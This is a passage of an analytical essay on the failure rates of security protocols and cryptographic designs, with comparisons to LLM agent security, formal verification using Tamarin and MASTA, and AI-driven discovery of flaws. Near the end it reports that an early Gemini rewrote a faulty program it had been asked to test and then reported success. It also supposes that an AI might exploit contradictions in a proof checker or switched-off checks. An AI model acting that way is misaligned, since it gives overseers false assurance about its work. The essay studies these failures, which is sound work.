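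The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. OFMC reports one on the Yahalom protocol in which a participant mistakes one type of data for another. In a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Holderbach modelled the same protocol differently and showed that it meets its specified goals. OFMC reports the same kind of attack on Lowe's repaired version of Needham–Schroeder, which Lowe and Meadows had each verified under their own assumptions.

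But some protocols looked sound only because nobody had examined them closely. Lowe and two colleagues ran model-checking software on the library and found attacks on 20 protocols already known to be insecure and on 10 that earlier authors had reported as secure. Human reviewers had missed a third of those 30 flawed protocols. Armando, Basin and colleagues found a new flaw in Denning and Sacco's shared-key protocol 21 years after its publication (*The AVISS Security Protocol Analysis Tool*, 2002).

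A fairer sample comes from ISO/IEC 9798, an international authentication standard that other standards require in banking and multimedia. A Japanese government committee asked for an analysis of the whole family of protocols, so nobody had selected them for looking suspicious. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication*, Basin, Cremers and Meier (2012) examined all 17 protocols and found attacks on five of them and on two protocol variants. In one attack, Alice believes that Bob has started a session with her when he was only replying to a message. In another, Bob concludes that Alice is online although she has taken no part.

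Many products need only a weak form of authentication, and most of those would have been safe anyway. But the standard had already been revised several times, sometimes to fix earlier weaknesses, so the 29% were still flawed after years of expert review. The standard never defined its threat model or the properties it was meant to achieve. Abadi and Needham's principles would not have prevented most of the weaknesses. Basin, Cremers and Meier propose two further principles that would have prevented most of them, although they chose these principles already knowing the flaws.

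*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger but less tidy sample. The researchers gathered 3,590 distinct model files for seven verification tools, mostly from public repositories, and ran each one. The tools returned a verdict of safe for 1,280 files and unsafe for 557, so 30% of those with a verdict were unsafe. Almost half of the files gave no verdict because they produced an error or ran out of time. The sample also includes several versions of famous protocols, some of which are flawed on purpose.

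*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) covers a complete group of designs outside protocols, all 69 in the first round of a competition for cryptography that resists quantum computers, run by the US standards agency NIST. It counts a design as broken if its smallest version was publicly known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, and counts doubtful cases as unbroken. A short post by Bernstein (2023) reports that 48% of all the designs had been broken by then, compared with 25% of those still unbroken after the first round and 36% of those NIST picked to continue. Keeping every unbroken design would have done better than NIST's choices, though those choices may also have attracted more attackers.

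NIST later advanced a design called SIKE a few weeks before researchers broke it. As Bernstein points out, if a process rejects every design known to be broken, none of its choices will have a known break on the day it makes them. Likewise, an agent will have no known vulnerabilities at launch if its builder has fixed every known attack.

Bernstein could not find a failure rate for designs with security proofs. One survey describes many "provably secure" systems that failed, but it does not report how many succeeded or how designs without proofs fared. The claim that proofs reduce risk also rests mainly on anecdotes. No one seems to have compiled failure rates for agent designs either, with or without proofs.

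### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that 30% of designs are flawed and that review catches half of the flawed ones, which are then discarded. Out of 1,000 designs, 300 are flawed and review rejects 150 of them. The other 850 pass, so a design that passes is still flawed with probability

0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18%

A proof could replace the review and reject every design with a flaw inside its model. If half of the flawed designs have their flaw outside the model, 150 of the 850 designs that pass are still flawed. That is 18%, the same share as with a reviewer who misses half of the flawed designs.

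If every design has to pass both checks, and the checks miss flaws independently, the probability falls to

0.075 / 0.775 ≈ 10%

The starting rate matters as much as the checks. With a rate of 62%, as in Clark and Jacob's library, the results are much worse:

| Designs flawed at the start | Still flawed after one check | Still flawed after both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 10% |
| 62% | 45% | 29% |

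The figures for both checks depend on the assumption that the reviewer and the model miss flaws independently, which is often wrong. The second check adds nothing, and the 30% row stays at 18%, if the reviewer overlooks exactly the flaws that the model leaves out, whereas no flawed design survives if the reviewer catches all of those flaws. Needham helped both to design the Needham–Schroeder protocol and to prove it secure, and the proof, like the design, failed to account for dishonest partners. The teams that analysed TLS 1.3 had partly different blind spots, but they still missed the Selfie attack.

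The calculation also assumes that designers throw away whatever fails. If they repaired every failure perfectly, the 18% would drop to 15%, but repairs can fail too, as the history of SPLICE/AS shows.

### Where the analogy with protocols breaks down

In some ways agents are harder to reason about than protocols. Nobody can write out a language model's steps in advance, and users describe its tasks in ordinary language that may be ambiguous. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) observed that agents have no equivalent of the Dolev–Yao model. Creating one would require a formal language for agents and their security properties, a model of what attackers can do, and theorems for combining proofs about separate parts. Dongol's PlanTERS has since supplied versions of the first two for agents with fixed plans, but it does not cover teams of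 agents.

Agents also change faster. The Needham–Schroeder messages are the same today as in 1978, so an old argument about them still applies. A company may give its agent a new model or connector in any month, and an argument about the old version may no longer apply. But a company that runs an agent on its own servers can patch it for all users at once, whereas every Wi-Fi device needed its own update after KRACK.

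But some claims about agents are much simpler than claims about protocols. Compare these two:

- Authentication: in every run, if Bob completes a session with Alice, then Alice earlier started one with Bob.
- A removed capability: in every run, the agent's process never opens a network connection.

The first claim links events on two machines, and an attacker can break that link by mixing messages from any number of sessions. The second claim rules out one kind of event, which the operating system can block at a single point. Whether the second claim is true does not depend on what the model reads or why it acts, so the analyst can assume that the model obeys the attacker completely. The argument therefore does not have to account for the model's behaviour, which is the hardest part of the problem.

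A safety argument stays simple only if its claim is narrow. It is easy to check that a process opens no network connection, but hard to check that no data can leave. Builders who restricted agents to approved websites had often enforced only a narrow restriction while claiming that no data could leave.

Rules for agents also seem to get tested sooner than protocols. There is good reason to expect this, because anyone with an account can try a rule on a real product, and the quick correction of Meta's diagram suggests it too. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the lethal trifecta is only 18 months old, too recent for anyone to have found a flaw that takes 17 years to notice. Some protocol flaws also surfaced quickly, such as Selfie and the attacks on the HB family.

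### Cheaper models of protocols

A proof like the 2020 one for WPA2 takes months of expert work, which helps explain why most protocols never get one. Language models could reduce that work, and Dongol has already used one to help write proofs.

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MASTA*, went further in November and automated the whole route from a written description to a Tamarin model. Their system divides the work among three language-model agents:

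1. The Architect lists the protocol's steps and turns each into a Tamarin rule. After each new rule, it runs Tamarin to check that honest participants can still complete the protocol.
2. The Auditor extracts the security requirements from the description and writes them as formal properties.
3. The Arbiter reads Tamarin's results and decides which agent should work next, but writes no part of the model itself.

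The system was tested on ten protocols and 139 altered versions, 38 of which contained a planted flaw. A task took 21 minutes on average. Tamarin reported a violation for every planted flaw, but this does not show that the models were right, because a badly built model may violate the relevant property for an unrelated reason, and that violation also counts as a detection. On the unaltered protocols, the generated properties matched an expert's about 70% of the time, even though the system had a template to follow. Agreement with the expert models' verdicts scored only 0.57 out of 1.

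Xiao and colleagues lowered that last score for suspiciously short proofs, because a security property can be trivially true. For example, if the protocol in a model can never start, no key exists, so the property "no attacker ever learns the key" holds. Tamarin will correctly report this, and a careless user will think the protocol is secure.

When Xiao and colleagues removed the Arbiter and let the other two agents judge their own work, the scores for properties, verdicts and planted flaws all fell to zero on the five protocols they tried. They conclude that an independent scheduler is essential, which is true of their system. But ordinary coding agents in the same study also checked their own work and scored far above zero. Claude Code, for example, matched 64% of the expert properties.

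The test was also easier than real work. Tamarin could finish analyzing each protocol within ten minutes without help. Xiao and colleagues wrote the protocol descriptions from existing models, whereas the WPA2 team had to start from the full Wi-Fi standard. Some of the public protocol models may also have been in the language models' training data.

Other 2026 studies are more cautious. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (September 2026) calls direct generation of Tamarin code "unreliable" and has a person review an intermediate description first. Li and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and reported a best score of 48.7 out of 100 across five tasks. The models were much better at explaining or completing formal code than at writing it from scratch. Newer models should do better.

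AI can also help after the model exists. Tamarin's search for a proof sometimes fails without an expert's help. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, to guide that search.

### Faster discovery of flaws

The same technology helps people who look for flaws. *AI is making software harder to secure* (Runtime Verification, 2026) describes a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic in which a script that prompted a model to look for exploits turned up 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. The models found exploits even in code that people had reviewed for decades. Runtime Verification sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers are alarmed. Also, the demonstration found flaws in programs, not in protocol designs.

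The four security incidents it describes from one week in spring 2026 are closer to the protocol cases. In each, the code worked as written, but the programmers had relied on something without treating it as critical. KelpDAO, for instance, lost $292 million after an attacker compromised a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. Trusting that verifier was an assumption about a participant, like Alice's trust in everyone she contacts.

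When attacks are easier to search for, a design's years without a published break should be judged by how much searching took place. WPA2's handshake went 14 years without a published break, but the KRACK attack was simple once someone thought of it, so those years reflected limited searching more than a strong design. A year of intensive automated search could be better evidence than a decade of occasional attention. But outsiders can use that evidence only if people report what they searched for and didn't find, which attackers have no reason to do.

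### Sloppy formal proofs

Making proofs easier to produce would not have prevented the failures in the table, because the proofs in those cases were already correct. The danger is that people will prove many more theorems without checking what the theorems are about.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a critique by formal verification researchers, describes several ways a machine-checked proof can mislead. A definition may accidentally make the theorem trivial. For example, a proof that a translated program behaves like the original may assume that the program always finishes, which could be what is in doubt.

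An AI system may also prove something about a simpler substitute for the real system. The critique describes an early version of Gemini that was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success, so it missed the bug, which was in the part it had replaced. Paulson made a similar substitution by hand when he verified a version of a protocol that used encryption, although the real design used exclusive-or.

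Even the proof checker can have flaws. A contradiction in its logic would let a user prove any statement, including false ones. Agda, a proof checker, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of such contradictions when the critique appeared. Some checkers also let users add assumptions or switch off checks. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might exploit any of these, though the critique reports no known case of one using an obscure contradiction. Developers can make checkers harder to exploit, and the makers of Lean now offer one meant to withstand deliberate cheating.

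A proof checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one the user needed. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which takes the expertise that automation was supposed to make unnecessary. The planted flaws in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark suggest an easy test that would help. Before trusting a model, a reviewer can damage the design on purpose and see whether the proof fails. If someone deletes Bob's name from Lowe's repaired protocol, for example, the proof of authentication should no longer work. The 2005 WPA2 model would have failed this test, because making a device repeat its packet numbers would not have changed the model, and the proof would still have held. The reviewer still has to think of repeating a packet number, but this is easier than finding the whole KRACK attack.
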